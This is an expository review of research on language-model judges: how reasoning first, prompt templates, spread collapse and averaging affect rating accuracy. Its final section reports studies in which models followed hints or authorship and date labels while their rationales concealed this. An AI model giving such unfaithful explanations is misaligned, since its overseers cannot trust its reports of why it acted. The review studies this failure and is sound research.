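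Ruiz and colleagues tested whether good reasoning leads to good predictions. They used Qwen3-32B as a reasoning model in every run, so the results can't show how well it would have done without reasoning. The model made ten attempts at each item, a second model graded every step of the reasoning, and the researchers kept the prediction with the best-graded reasoning. This method works well in mathematics.

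Choosing among ten attempts by the quality of their reasoning didn't improve sarcasm ratings. The average error was 1.01 points on the six-point scale, compared with 1.00 for a single attempt. Always picking the best of the ten in hindsight would have cut the error to 0.51, so the attempts included better predictions, but reasoning quality was not a useful guide to which ones they were. A faulty step usually spoils the answer in mathematics, whereas two lines of reasoning about sarcasm may disagree on whether a reply is sincere or mocking and both accurately describe how some of the annotators read it.

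Averaging the ten predictions reduced the error to 0.91. This is weak evidence about reasoning, because with this error measure the error of an average can never exceed the average error of the individual predictions. Telling the model to consider different perspectives also helped, by a small but statistically significant margin. Predicting individual annotators' answers was harder. On irony, a single attempt was wrong 43% of the time, while guessing each annotator's usual answer was wrong 30% of the time.

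Moral verdicts are further from style, but they also lack an answer key. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios, including trolley problems and dilemmas about pandemic triage, to five models in "instant" mode (thinking off or at its lowest setting) and in thinking mode. Agreement between the models, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.781 in instant mode and 0.789 in thinking mode, a difference too small to be meaningful. Nobody collected human verdicts on these scenarios, so the study can't show whether thinking brings the models closer to people.

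Thinking may have helped on the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed in instant mode. Alpha rose from 0.08 to 0.23, but the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.05 to 0.36. Some increase was likely even without thinking, because Madur picked these scenarios for their disagreement in instant mode, and a set chosen for unusually high disagreement tends to show less of it the second time. The other 79 scenarios began with complete agreement, so their agreement could only stay the same or fall.

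Thinking mode changed few verdicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash changed their majority verdict on 1% of scenarios, and Qwen3.5, which changed most often, did so on 9%. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for the verdict, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. The amount of thinking varied widely between models. Claude used an average of 33 tokens (short pieces of text) and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Even in instant mode, the prompt asked for two or three sentences of reasoning after the verdict, so the comparison is between thinking before the verdict and giving the verdict first.

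Reasoning may also help a judge ignore irrelevant information, as it seemed to with padded answers, though the evidence here is only ten scenarios. Each of these base scenarios came in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's nationality or age. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten in instant mode and on one in thinking mode, and GPT-5.5 went from two to one.

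### What is there to agree with when readers differ?

The main experiment in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* shows that readers sometimes agree very little with one another. The reasoning models were the writers, so the experiment doesn't test whether reasoning improves a judge. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote stories, which the researchers paired with stories by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the same premise. Seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs on the same five attributes and said which story they preferred overall.

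Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.070, and any two readers chose the same story 53.9% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Averaging all seven readers helps a little, but the benefit varies by attribute. The average had a reliability of 0.62 and a ceiling of about 0.79 for empathy, but a reliability of 0.12 and a ceiling of about 0.35 for narrative complexity. Narrative complexity was the only attribute on which written reasons had helped with the older stories, so that gain may be undetectable with well-matched modern stories.

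The readers seem to have judged carefully. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. For six of the seven, at least one attribute matched their overall choice well (Cohen's kappa of 0.47 to 0.83), so each of them had consistent preferences. Those preferences differed, with some readers putting more weight on engagement and authenticity than others. They could still agree when the difference between two stories was large enough, as on three pairs where all seven preferred the same one.

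The researchers combined the best judge for each attribute, and this combination scored the reasoning model's story higher in 59 of 60 pairs, although those stories received only 55.2% of readers' votes. For the DeepSeek pairs, readers leaned towards V3, but the judges scored R1 higher in 19 of 20. The judges also tended to give stories with shorter sentences higher scores for engagement.

Writing reasons first reduced this one-sidedness somewhat. Leaving out ties, Llama favoured the reasoning model's story in 99% of comparisons when it rated directly and 87% when it wrote its reasons first, while readers favoured it in 58% across the five attributes. To match the readers, a judge would often have to report that the two stories are about equally liked, and a prompt that asks for an analysis and one score doesn't encourage that answer.

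Judges also disagree outside fiction. Feng, Wang and colleagues had 20 graduate students compare answers from SAGE and found incompatible verdicts on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, the figures were 7.2% and 25.0%. This comparison favors Gemini because different students saw the two orders of each pair, so the students' figures include differences of opinion between people. Gemini's figures reflect only whether it contradicted itself.

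### Which disagreements could written reasons repair?

Two judges may prefer different texts because they assess the texts' attributes differently or because they give those attributes different weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by having 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of replies, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, correctness and level of detail.

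When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on which reply had more of a given attribute in 85.9% of comparisons, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two replies about home workouts, but all 19 found one reply more specific, and all 18 with a stable view found the other more insightful. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 selected pairs, agreeing on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attributes. The judges' figures are somewhat high because they leave out comparisons where a judge changed its answer when the replies swapped places.

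What differed was how much each attribute counted. Cao and colleagues model a judge's choice as

P(judge prefers A) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)

where each d records which reply has more of an attribute, each w is the weight that the judge gives that attribute, b is any constant leaning, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Suppose reply A is warmer (d = 1) and reply B is more concise (d = −1 for concision). A judge with weights of 1.2 for warmth and 0.6 for concision gets a sum of 0.6 and prefers A with a probability of 65%. With the weights reversed, the probability is 35%. Both judges have read the replies in exactly the same way.

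In the real data, each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges. One Gemma model gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Even when two judges agreed on all of the attributes, at least 20, on which both gave a definite judgment, they chose different winners 14.5% of the time.

Reasoning can help a judge that has missed or misread something by making it look again. In *JudgeProfile*, this applies mainly to checkable attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in only 64.2% of comparisons and on whether the final answer was correct in 66.0%, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Thinking mode also helped Jayarao and colleagues' models most on checkable questions. Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, since all the story judges leaned the same way and the readers didn't share that leaning.

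Reasoning is much less likely to help if the judge notices everything but weights it wrongly. A judge that writes "this reply is warm but wordy" still has to decide how much wordiness should lower the rating, and the right answer depends on whose preferences count. People or models preferred longer replies in one of the datasets and shorter ones in another. Cao and colleagues kept the judges' attribute ratings and learned new weights from labelled examples. This raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

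A third problem is that a judge's priorities can shift from one comparison to the next. Feng, Wang and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistency by 16.1%. Because the criteria still came from the judge, its more consistent ratings are not necessarily closer to readers' judgments.

Rating a single attribute avoids some of these problems, but even warmth has several parts. Two judges can both notice how quickly the reply about the failed driving test turns to advice, yet one gives it a 4 and the other a 3 because they disagree about how much the advice weakens the sympathy. Written reasons may reveal that disagreement, but only readers' own scores can show which judge is closer to how readers see the reply.

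## Why can writing reasons first change a rating, or make it worse?

When a judge writes its reasons first, the score depends on those reasons as well as on the text. This can raise or lower all of a judge's scores, and it can erase small differences between texts. Written reasons may also override a more accurate overall impression, though the evidence for this is weaker.

### How the judge's own words move the score

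Suppose a prompt asks the judge to point out the problems in the reply about the failed driving test. The judge writes that the reply turns to advice too quickly, and after listing faults it is likely to give a low score. If the prompt instead asks how the same reply comforts the person, the judge writes about sympathy and a high score becomes more likely.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, measured how large such effects can be. They had four OpenAI models from 2023 rate 25 sets of machine-written dialogues from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). The models had to answer in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. The study varied whether the template included a field for reasons and whether that field came before or after the score. The table gives average scores for three of the models.

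| Judge | Score only | Score, then reasons | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

The June version of GPT-4 was 2.08 points harsher when it wrote its reasons before the score than when it gave the score first. Asking for reasons after the score changed its ratings by only 0.13 points, so nearly all of the shift came from the order. The November version was instead 0.95 points harsher when asked for reasons, and putting them before the score made almost no difference. A score shift measured on one model may therefore not hold for its successor.

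The rest of the prompt probably amplified the shift. One of its five special rules was to give the number of issues priority over their impact, and a judge that has just listed the issues can count them. When Chen and colleagues removed the rules and rated one set of dialogues 50 times per condition, most scores fell and the conditions differed less.

Chen and colleagues suggest that writing reasons first leads to more comprehensive evaluations. That may be true, but they did not compare the scores with human ratings, so we can't tell whether the change in scores made the judge more accurate. Every set contained at least one problem, so a score of 3.26 might be too lenient, but it might also be fair if the dialogues were only a little repetitive.

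### Two early comparisons with human ratings

Jia and colleagues did have human ratings, and reasoning first beat rating first on 12 of their 14 metrics, though many of those metrics combine the same counts in different ways. The judge was Falcon-7b-instruct, a small open model from 2023. The texts were customer dialogues from inside Amazon, and people had rated 59% of them unsatisfactory.

| | Rating first | Reasoning first |
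|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfactory dialogues recognised | 100% | 86% |
| Satisfactory dialogues recognised | 1% | 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 59% | 67% |
| Pearson's r with human ratings | 0.07 | 0.28 |

With rating first, Jia and colleagues' judge called almost every dialogue unsatisfactory. Calling all of them unsatisfactory would be right 59% of the time. Reasoning first made this judge more lenient, but it made most of Chen and colleagues' judges harsher. The prompts may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' JSON template asked the judge to point out issues, while Jia and colleagues' reasoning-first prompt listed four neutral aspects to analyse. Jia and colleagues' rating-first prompt had no such list, so the gain may come from the list instead of the order. Even with reasoning first, their judge was poor, with a correlation of 0.28.

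Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, more cleanly separated the effect of how the rating was requested from the effect of the reasons. They had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies under four prompts that differed only in the final instruction. The first demanded only a score, and the second asked how good the text was on a scale without restricting the answer. The third asked for a rating and then an explanation, and the fourth asked for an analysis and then a rating. For every text, they sampled 20 answers and averaged the scores. The table gives the correlation (r) with human ratings.

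| Attribute | Score only | Free answer | Rating first | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Summaries: consistency | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Summaries: fluency | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Summaries: relevance | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Replies: naturalness | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Replies: coherence | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
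| Replies: engagingness | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Replies: use of given facts | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Reasoning first did best on average, but rating first achieved about three quarters of the same gain over the score-only prompt. The explanations in the rating-first prompt cannot have helped, because ChatGPT wrote them after the score. The free-answer prompt achieved more than half of the gain, although ChatGPT mostly responded with just a number. Much of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore comes from the wording "score only" making the ratings worse. Chiang and Lee suggest, but did not test, that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain, and that such ratings are closer to people's.

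Reasoning first gave a higher correlation than rating first on seven of the eight attributes, by about 0.05 on average, but Chiang and Lee don't consider either order clearly better. Their other measure, Kendall's tau, can't be used to compare the two orders for the chatbot replies, since the printed values are identical on all four attributes, probably because of a copying error.

These results come from models that are now three years old. Newer studies compare reasoning first with giving no written reasons. Feng, Wang and colleagues found that most judges became less consistent on easy comparisons when the prompt allowed only a verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that rating without written reasons was usually more accurate. Neither study tested giving the rating first and the reasons afterward, so their results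 can't separate the effect of asking for reasons from the effect of the reasons themselves.

### A template that undoes the instruction

When Chen and colleagues swapped two fields in a template, GPT-4's scores shifted by two points. It's easy to make this kind of swap by accident. For example, the prompt for Zhang and colleagues' persona-consistency judge calls for analysis first, but its output template lists the score first.

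A model that fills in this template from the top has to find three to five quotations as evidence for a number it has already written. The prompt also tells the model to look for signs that an answer falls short of the high scores before giving it a middling-to-high one, but the template leaves no room for that search.

The judges may still have reasoned before rating. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main judge and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 as checks, all with default thinking settings. If thinking mode was on, a reasoning trace came before the template. If it was off, the judge probably rated first, whatever order the prompt specified. Zhang and colleagues did not test the effect of order. Their correlations differed by only 0.019 on average across the three judges, but all three used the same template, so this doesn't rule out a shared score shift.

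The remedy is to put the reasoning field first and the score last. The order matters most when software forces the model to follow the template exactly, because a model without thinking mode then has nowhere else to write its analysis.

### How a rationale removes small differences

Wang and colleagues measured how sure judges are of their scores when they rate immediately and when they write a short explanation first. They tested GPT-4o and three small open models, including the specialised judge Prometheus 2. Each judge rated replies from 1 to 9. The researchers used the probability of each score to calculate the standard deviation, which is large when the judge spreads its probability over several scores.

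On RewardBench, GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.82 points when it rated directly and 0.31 when it wrote an explanation first. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.48. This narrowing is called spread collapse. After writing one explanation, the judge gives the score that matches it and loses most of its initial uncertainty.

The researchers then measured each judge's accuracy, meaning how often it gave the better of two replies the higher score, with a tie counting half. They compared the accuracy of each judge's single most likely score with that of its probability-weighted score. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

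| Judge | Most likely score, reasoning first | Most likely score, direct | Weighted score, reasoning first | Weighted score, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

When they explained first, the three small judges lost 8.5 points on average with weighted scores, but 2.2 points with the most likely score, which ignores the spread of probability across scores. Roughly a quarter of the loss therefore seems to come from explanations that led the judge to a worse score, and the rest from losing that spread.

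The spread is useful mainly because it breaks ties. When Llama rated directly, its most likely score was the same for both replies in 35% of pairs. In those pairs, the weighted score favoured the better reply 69% of the time, whereas a tie counts as 50%. This adds 0.35 × 19 ≈ 6.7 points, almost the whole gap between 72.2% and 79.3%.

The two replies with weighted warmth scores of 3.85 and 4.15, and a most likely score of 4 each, give a small example of the same loss. Suppose the judge now writes a rationale for each reply, then puts 98% of its probability on 4 and 1% each on 3 and 5. Both weighted scores become 4.00, so they no longer rank one reply above the other. This can happen even if neither rationale contains a mistake.

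A narrower spread does not always reduce accuracy. GPT-4o's spread shrank more than Llama's, but explanations lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points on RewardBench and raised it slightly, from 83.2% to 83.6%, on MT-Bench, a second set of paired replies. A strong judge's explanation may add about as much information as it removes.

Explanations also helped the small judges when they read two replies at once and chose the better one. On RewardBench, explanations raised Llama's accuracy from 68.6% to 74.2% and Prometheus 2's from 48.8% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues think a small judge needs the extra steps to handle two texts together. But GPT-4o ranked whole sets of replies better when it wrote the ranking immediately. On MT-Bench, it ordered 86.8% of pairs correctly this way, and 83.7% when it first compared the replies two at a time.

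These are judgments of overall quality, and the researchers tried only one way of asking for an explanation in each setting. On RewardBench's maths and programming problems, the small judges lost 10 to 16 points when they explained first, whereas thinking mode had greatly helped Jayarao and colleagues' small judges on the same part of the benchmark. A short explanation evidently doesn't work as well as a trained reasoning trace on such problems.

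*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* has the closest evidence on tone. Its Llama judge gave far more ties on authenticity when it reasoned first, but fewer on the other attributes, so a narrower spread of ratings can't be the whole explanation. All five judge configurations, including Llama rating directly, also strongly preferred the reasoning models' stories, which hid differences between readers. The combined judge agreed with individual readers only 64.9% of the time, and no better than chance on the DeepSeek pairs.

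### What averaging over several rationales restores

A rationale may settle the score at 4, while another rationale for the same reply would have settled it at 3. The total variance of a judge's scores for one text has two parts:

Var(score) = average of Var(score | rationale) + Var of the average score given each rationale

Spread collapse leaves very little variation in the score after any one rationale. The rest of the variation is disagreement between rationales, which a judge that writes only one can't show. Sampling several rationales and averaging their scores accounts for that disagreement. If 35% of the rationales for reply A lead to a 3, 45% to a 4 and 20% to a 5, the average approaches 3.85 again as more are sampled.

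But recovering a small difference takes many rationales. The table shows how often reply B would have a higher average score than reply A if each reply's rationales led to scores in the same proportions as the judge's original probabilities. The values for 5 and 20 rationales are approximate.

| Rationales per reply | B ahead (correct) | Tie | A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 34% | 22% |
| 5 | 67% | 14% | 19% |
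| 20 | 88% | 4% | 8% |

Repeated ratings vary enough to make averaging them worthwhile. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) sampled ten ratings per response at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the model's choice of words fairly random. At least one rating in five differed from the most frequent score for that response. At a temperature near 0, a judge writes almost the same rationale every time. Zhang and colleagues averaged three calls per answer at a temperature of 0.1, which probably restored little.

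Averaging may also explain why Chiang and Lee's results favour reasoning while Wang and colleagues' mostly don't. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 answers per text under every prompt, so their reasoning-first judge had 20 rationales. Wang and colleagues' judge had one, and they note that they did not test averaging over many. Chiang and Lee also found that a score-only judge correlated much less with human ratings at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0, while temperature hardly affected the prompts that asked for explanations. That fits the idea that score-only ratings relied on variation between samples. But the two studies used different models and texts, so averaging is only a possible explanation.

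Averaging can't correct a shift that all the rationales share. If the model is prompted to look for problems, 20 rationales will list problems, and their average score will be as harsh as a single one. Averaging also requires more output. Twenty rationales of 50 words each come to 1,000 words for each text rated, while a direct rating weighted by the model's probabilities takes one number, provided that the company behind the model reveals those probabilities.

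### Do words crowd out the overall impression?

Psychologists have found that putting an impression into words can make people's judgments worse. In *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories* (1990), Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and had some of them write a description of the robber's face. Later, 38% of those people picked the robber from a set of similar photographs, compared with 64% of the others. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment in 2014, writing a description lowered correct identifications by about 16 percentage points if people wrote it shortly before choosing, and by about 4 if they wrote it straight after the video.

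An experiment in *Thinking Too Much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) is closer to what a judge does. Students tasted and rated five strawberry jams, and some first analysed why they liked or disliked each one. Ratings correlated with those of trained tasters at about 0.55 for students who skipped this analysis and 0.11 for those who did it. Wilson and Schooler think that people wrote down reasons that came to mind easily and sounded plausible, then adjusted their ratings to fit them.

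Liu, Geng and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They compared models with and without step-by-step reasoning on tasks where deliberation makes people worse, such as recognising faces. Reasoning also made the models much worse on some of these tasks, but not on others.

A model judging warmth could make the same mistake as the jam tasters. It is easy to write that a reply gives advice in its third sentence, and harder to explain why "that's a rotten day" sounds kind. Once the model has written down the easy reason, it may give that reason too much weight. In terms of the weights that Cao and colleagues estimated, writing a rationale would raise the weight of whatever is easiest to name. The comparison with face recognition is weaker, because the people in that research had only their memory of the face, while the model still has the whole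 reply when it chooses a score.

*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models and found that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and logic. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) cites this finding and proposes that more reasoning helps when one can tell which steps are well grounded, and otherwise mostly adds noise. An arithmetic step is easy to check, but nothing in the text can confirm that giving advice early makes a reply exactly one point less warm. This would explain why reasoning often fails to help with rating personality and tone, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes those ratings worse.

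Evidence from other social tasks is mixed. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped models with questions about social intent, where they had to look past the literal meaning. It hurt on some other kinds of question, where their first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on inferring what other people think and believe. Models failed more often when they deliberated at length and did best with moderate reasoning. Limiting the length of the reasoning also improved the results, which suggests that long deliberation caused some of the failures, though harder questions might also have led to both. All of these questions have correct answers, unlike a warmth rating.

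The crowding-out idea is largely unproved for personality. It can't explain the null results on self-report, because the direct ratings barely correlated with the questionnaires and so had little accuracy to lose. It fits the story ratings better, since reasoning before rating lowered the correlation with readers' ratings on every attribute except narrative complexity, the easiest to describe in words. But those drops were within the margin of error, and spread collapse could also have caused them.

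Averaging over many rationales would help distinguish the two explanations. It should restore most of the lost accuracy if the problem is spread collapse, but not if the rationales all overweight the same easily named features, because the average will overweight them too. Chiang and Lee's engagingness ratings come closest to such a test. With 20 rationales per reply, ChatGPT reached a correlation of 0.63, compared with 0.56 for the score-only prompt and 0.61 for free answers. Writing rationales does not seem to have made the ratings less accurate there, but one attribute and one model from 2023 are too little evidence to draw the same conclusion about warmth or charm.

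## Do the written reasons show what drove the score?

A judge's written reasons may not show what drove its score. When the judge writes its reasons first, the score tends to follow them, but something it never mentions may have shaped those reasons. A judge that rates first has already given its score when it starts to explain it. People who run chatbots may still treat the reasons as an explanation of the score when they decide what to change in the replies.

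### Plausible, consistent and faithful

A rationale is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, and consistent if it supports the score. It is faithful only if it names the features of the text that determined the score.

Suppose a judge reads a long reply to the person who failed the driving test. The reply opens with two kind sentences and continues with a lot of practical detail about rebooking. The judge gives it 5 for warmth and writes, "The reply comforts the person and treats the failure as normal." This is plausible, because the kind sentences are there, and consistent, because comfort is a good reason for a high warmth score. To find out whether it is also faithful, a researcher has the same judge rate three altered versions:

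| | With the practical detail | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| With the kind sentences | 5 | 3 |
| Without the kind sentences | 5 | 3 |

Removing the kind sentences from the reply doesn't change the score, but removing the practical detail lowers it by two points. The judge was rewarding length. Reading the rationale more carefully couldn't reveal this, because everything in it is true of the reply.

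Real judges respond to several features at once, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures it by comparing how much each piece of information affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mention it. In one medical question, the patient's living conditions and medical history had the largest effects on Claude's answers (at least 0.38 on the study's scale). Claude's explanations often left these out but always mentioned the physical examination findings, which had an effect of 0.05. Every model had a low faithfulness score on this question, so it illustrates the method rather than typical results.

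A prompt can also make explanations more plausible but less faithful. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to change their own decision about it. Faithfulness is easy to check here by seeing whether the decision changes. Larger models did better. Using a rationale in the prompt to guide the edits made them smaller and closer to the evidence that people had picked out, but less faithful.

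### Testing for causes

Researchers have two main ways to test whether the written reasons show what drove the score. They can change a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a label naming the text's author, and see whether the score changes and whether the rationale mentions the cue. Or they can edit or replace the rationale and see whether the score changes.

The swap test makes sense only if the model writes its reasons before the score, and in that case the test is easy to pass. Because of spread collapse, replacing a positive rationale with a complaint that the reply is curt will probably lower the score.

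But passing the swap test doesn't make a rationale faithful. Suppose a reply's length makes the judge begin with "This thoughtful reply", and that opening leads to a 5. The rationale produced the score but never mentions length, and only the cue test would reveal that length influenced the judge.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested whether models follow reasons inserted into their hidden thinking, and whether they disclose those reasons. One inserted reason was that the model should leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted reasons affected the answers, but the models didn't disclose this. The study did not use a rating task.

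### Hints that models use and leave out

Much of this research goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023), which showed that models can pick an answer because of a bias in the prompt, then justify it with step-by-step reasoning that doesn't mention the bias. At the time, many people hoped such reasoning would show how a model reached its answer.

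Even models trained to reason at length can leave out what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, put the answer to a question into the prompt as a hint. The models often followed the hint but rarely mentioned it in their reasoning.

Models often mention a hint in their thinking but not in their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on multiple-choice knowledge questions with misleading hints, and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 11.8% of these cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither its thinking nor its answer. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence more than half the time. The gap was wider for some models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned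 hints in 93% of its thinking traces and in none of its answers.

Faithfulness percentages are rough. In *Lie to Me*, one automatic method classified 69.7% of the cases as faithful and another classified 82.6%. Still, a thinking-mode judge's short explanation is probably a worse guide to its score than its reasoning trace, which the model's developer may not show.

### Labels that move a judge's verdict

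Judges of writing behave similarly. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose the better of two texts and give a brief reason. One set of 100 pairs contained answers to factual questions, and another contained short creative pieces. They attached made-up labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 for one and 2025 for the other, and then swapped the labels.

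The labels' effect on the choices is easiest to calculate in an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, reported in *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). GPT-4o chose the first story in 77% of pairs when it carried the 2025 label and in 61% when it carried the 1950 label, so at least 16 of the 100 verdicts must have reversed. If GPT-4o had named the label whenever the label decided the verdict, at least 16% of its rationales would have mentioned it, but none did.

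The table gives the 2026 results for the date labels on the creative pieces. By the same reasoning, each number in the middle column is also the minimum share of rationales that would mention the date if the judge always disclosed what affected its score.

| Judge | Shift toward the text labelled 2025 (points) | Rationales that mention the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% |
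| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% |

On the factual answers, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its rationales and Qwen in 57%, while the date labels shifted their verdicts by 37 and 32 points. Both mention rates exceed the corresponding shifts, so these two judges may have been fairly open about the date's influence. The date is a reasonable basis for preferring one factual answer to another, since an explanation from 1950 may be outdated, but it's a poor reason to prefer one story to another. Judges may therefore mention a cue when it sounds like a good reason and leave it out when it doesn't, though two judges are too few to establish this. Labels saying who wrote the text also shifted verdicts, in favor of human authors over language models, and the judges almost never mentioned them.

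Two features of the design make judges less likely to mention the labels. The required format puts the choice before the reason, so these judges rated first and explained afterwards. Under the published prompt, they also had to explain why the chosen text was better, which encourages comments on its content. The rationales are still just as misleading to someone who relies on them, but the experiment can't show whether a judge that reasons first would mention the labels.

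### Five label conditions for summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) compared several ways of asking five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a verdict. The models judged summaries of documents on subjects such as business and science, so the study didn't test judgments of personality or tone.

Directly checking whether a rationale is faithful would require knowing everything that affected the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues test a more limited property, which they call cue invariance:

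p(verdict | texts, cue) = p(verdict | texts)

If the texts stay the same, changing the cue shouldn't change the probability of any verdict or the explanation. This requirement is separate from faithfulness. A judge that wrote "I chose the first summary because its label says a language model wrote it" would be faithful but would not meet this requirement. A judge could also ignore every label and still give false reasons based on the text.

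Each judge compared two summaries of the same document under five conditions:

- Blind: the summaries have no labels.
- True: one label says that a language model wrote the summary, and the other says that traditional software did.
- Flipped: the two labels change places.
- Placebo: the labels look credible but carry no information.
- Reveal-after: the judge decides with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and can revise its verdict.

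In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so even the "true" labels were arbitrary. When two people compared the summaries of 100 documents, one called 94 pairs ties and the other 92.

The judges also followed different procedures. The basic judge gives a verdict and then a short explanation. The criteria judge is told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The evidence-first judge must write notes with quotations before giving any scores. The table shows how Gemma-2-9B judged 1,000 pairs.

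| Procedure | Labels | First summary better | Second summary better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Blind | 540 | 460 | 0 |
| Basic | True | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Criteria | Blind | 97 | 63 | 840 |
| Criteria | True | 680 | 105 | 215 |
| Evidence first | Blind | 34 | 29 | 937 |
| Evidence first | True | 39 | 36 | 925 |

Across the five judges, the labels raised the share of verdicts for the first summary by 29 to 49 percentage points with the basic procedure, by 55 to 71 with the criteria, and by at most 1 with evidence first. The criteria judge looks worse than the basic one partly because they start from different shares. A judge that never ties already picks the first summary in about half of the pairs, so that share can rise by only about 50 points. Still, listing criteria did not protect the judge from the labels. The printed criteria prompt puts the verdict before the explanation,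 so the judge may not have worked through the criteria in writing.

### What the label results can't settle

If judges favour whichever summary carries the language-model label, swapping the labels should reverse their choices, but it didn't. With the basic procedure, Gemma still chose the first summary in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and Mistral chose it in all of them. The main text describes the basic judge as barely affected by flipped labels, while the appendix describes the same judge as strongly affected. The safest conclusion is that labels disturbed the verdicts, not that judges relied on the labels' content. Placebo labels disturbed the verdicts too, with Gemma choosing the first summary in 960 pairs and Qwen2.5 choosing the second in 770.

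The reveal-after results are also hard to interpret. After seeing the true labels, judges changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases with the basic procedure and in 5% to 22% with evidence first. When Mistral saw each condition separately, it chose the first summary in every pair under both flipped and true labels, so the labels alone can't explain why it changed 76% of its verdicts after the reveal. It may have treated the correction as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

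When the texts were identical and only the labels differed, the judges called 97.6% to 98.7% of the pairs ties. Labels therefore seem to matter mainly when the texts differ enough for the judge to justify a preference. Tapwal and colleagues don't state which procedure produced this result.

They also measured how much the explanation changed when labels appeared but the verdict stayed the same. Their measure converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculates

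drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

which is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for opposite ones. They report a drift of 0.75 to 0.81, which would mean a cosine similarity between −0.50 and −0.62. Two explanations of the same pair would hardly ever be that far apart, so the figure may be on another scale, such as the share of explanations that changed by more than some threshold. Their measure of whether an explanation's wording leans toward the favoured label reached 0.43 for Mistral and was below 0.10 for three other judges. Without a figure for the blind condition, one can't tell whether 0.43 is high. The study is therefore better evidence about verdicts than about explanations.

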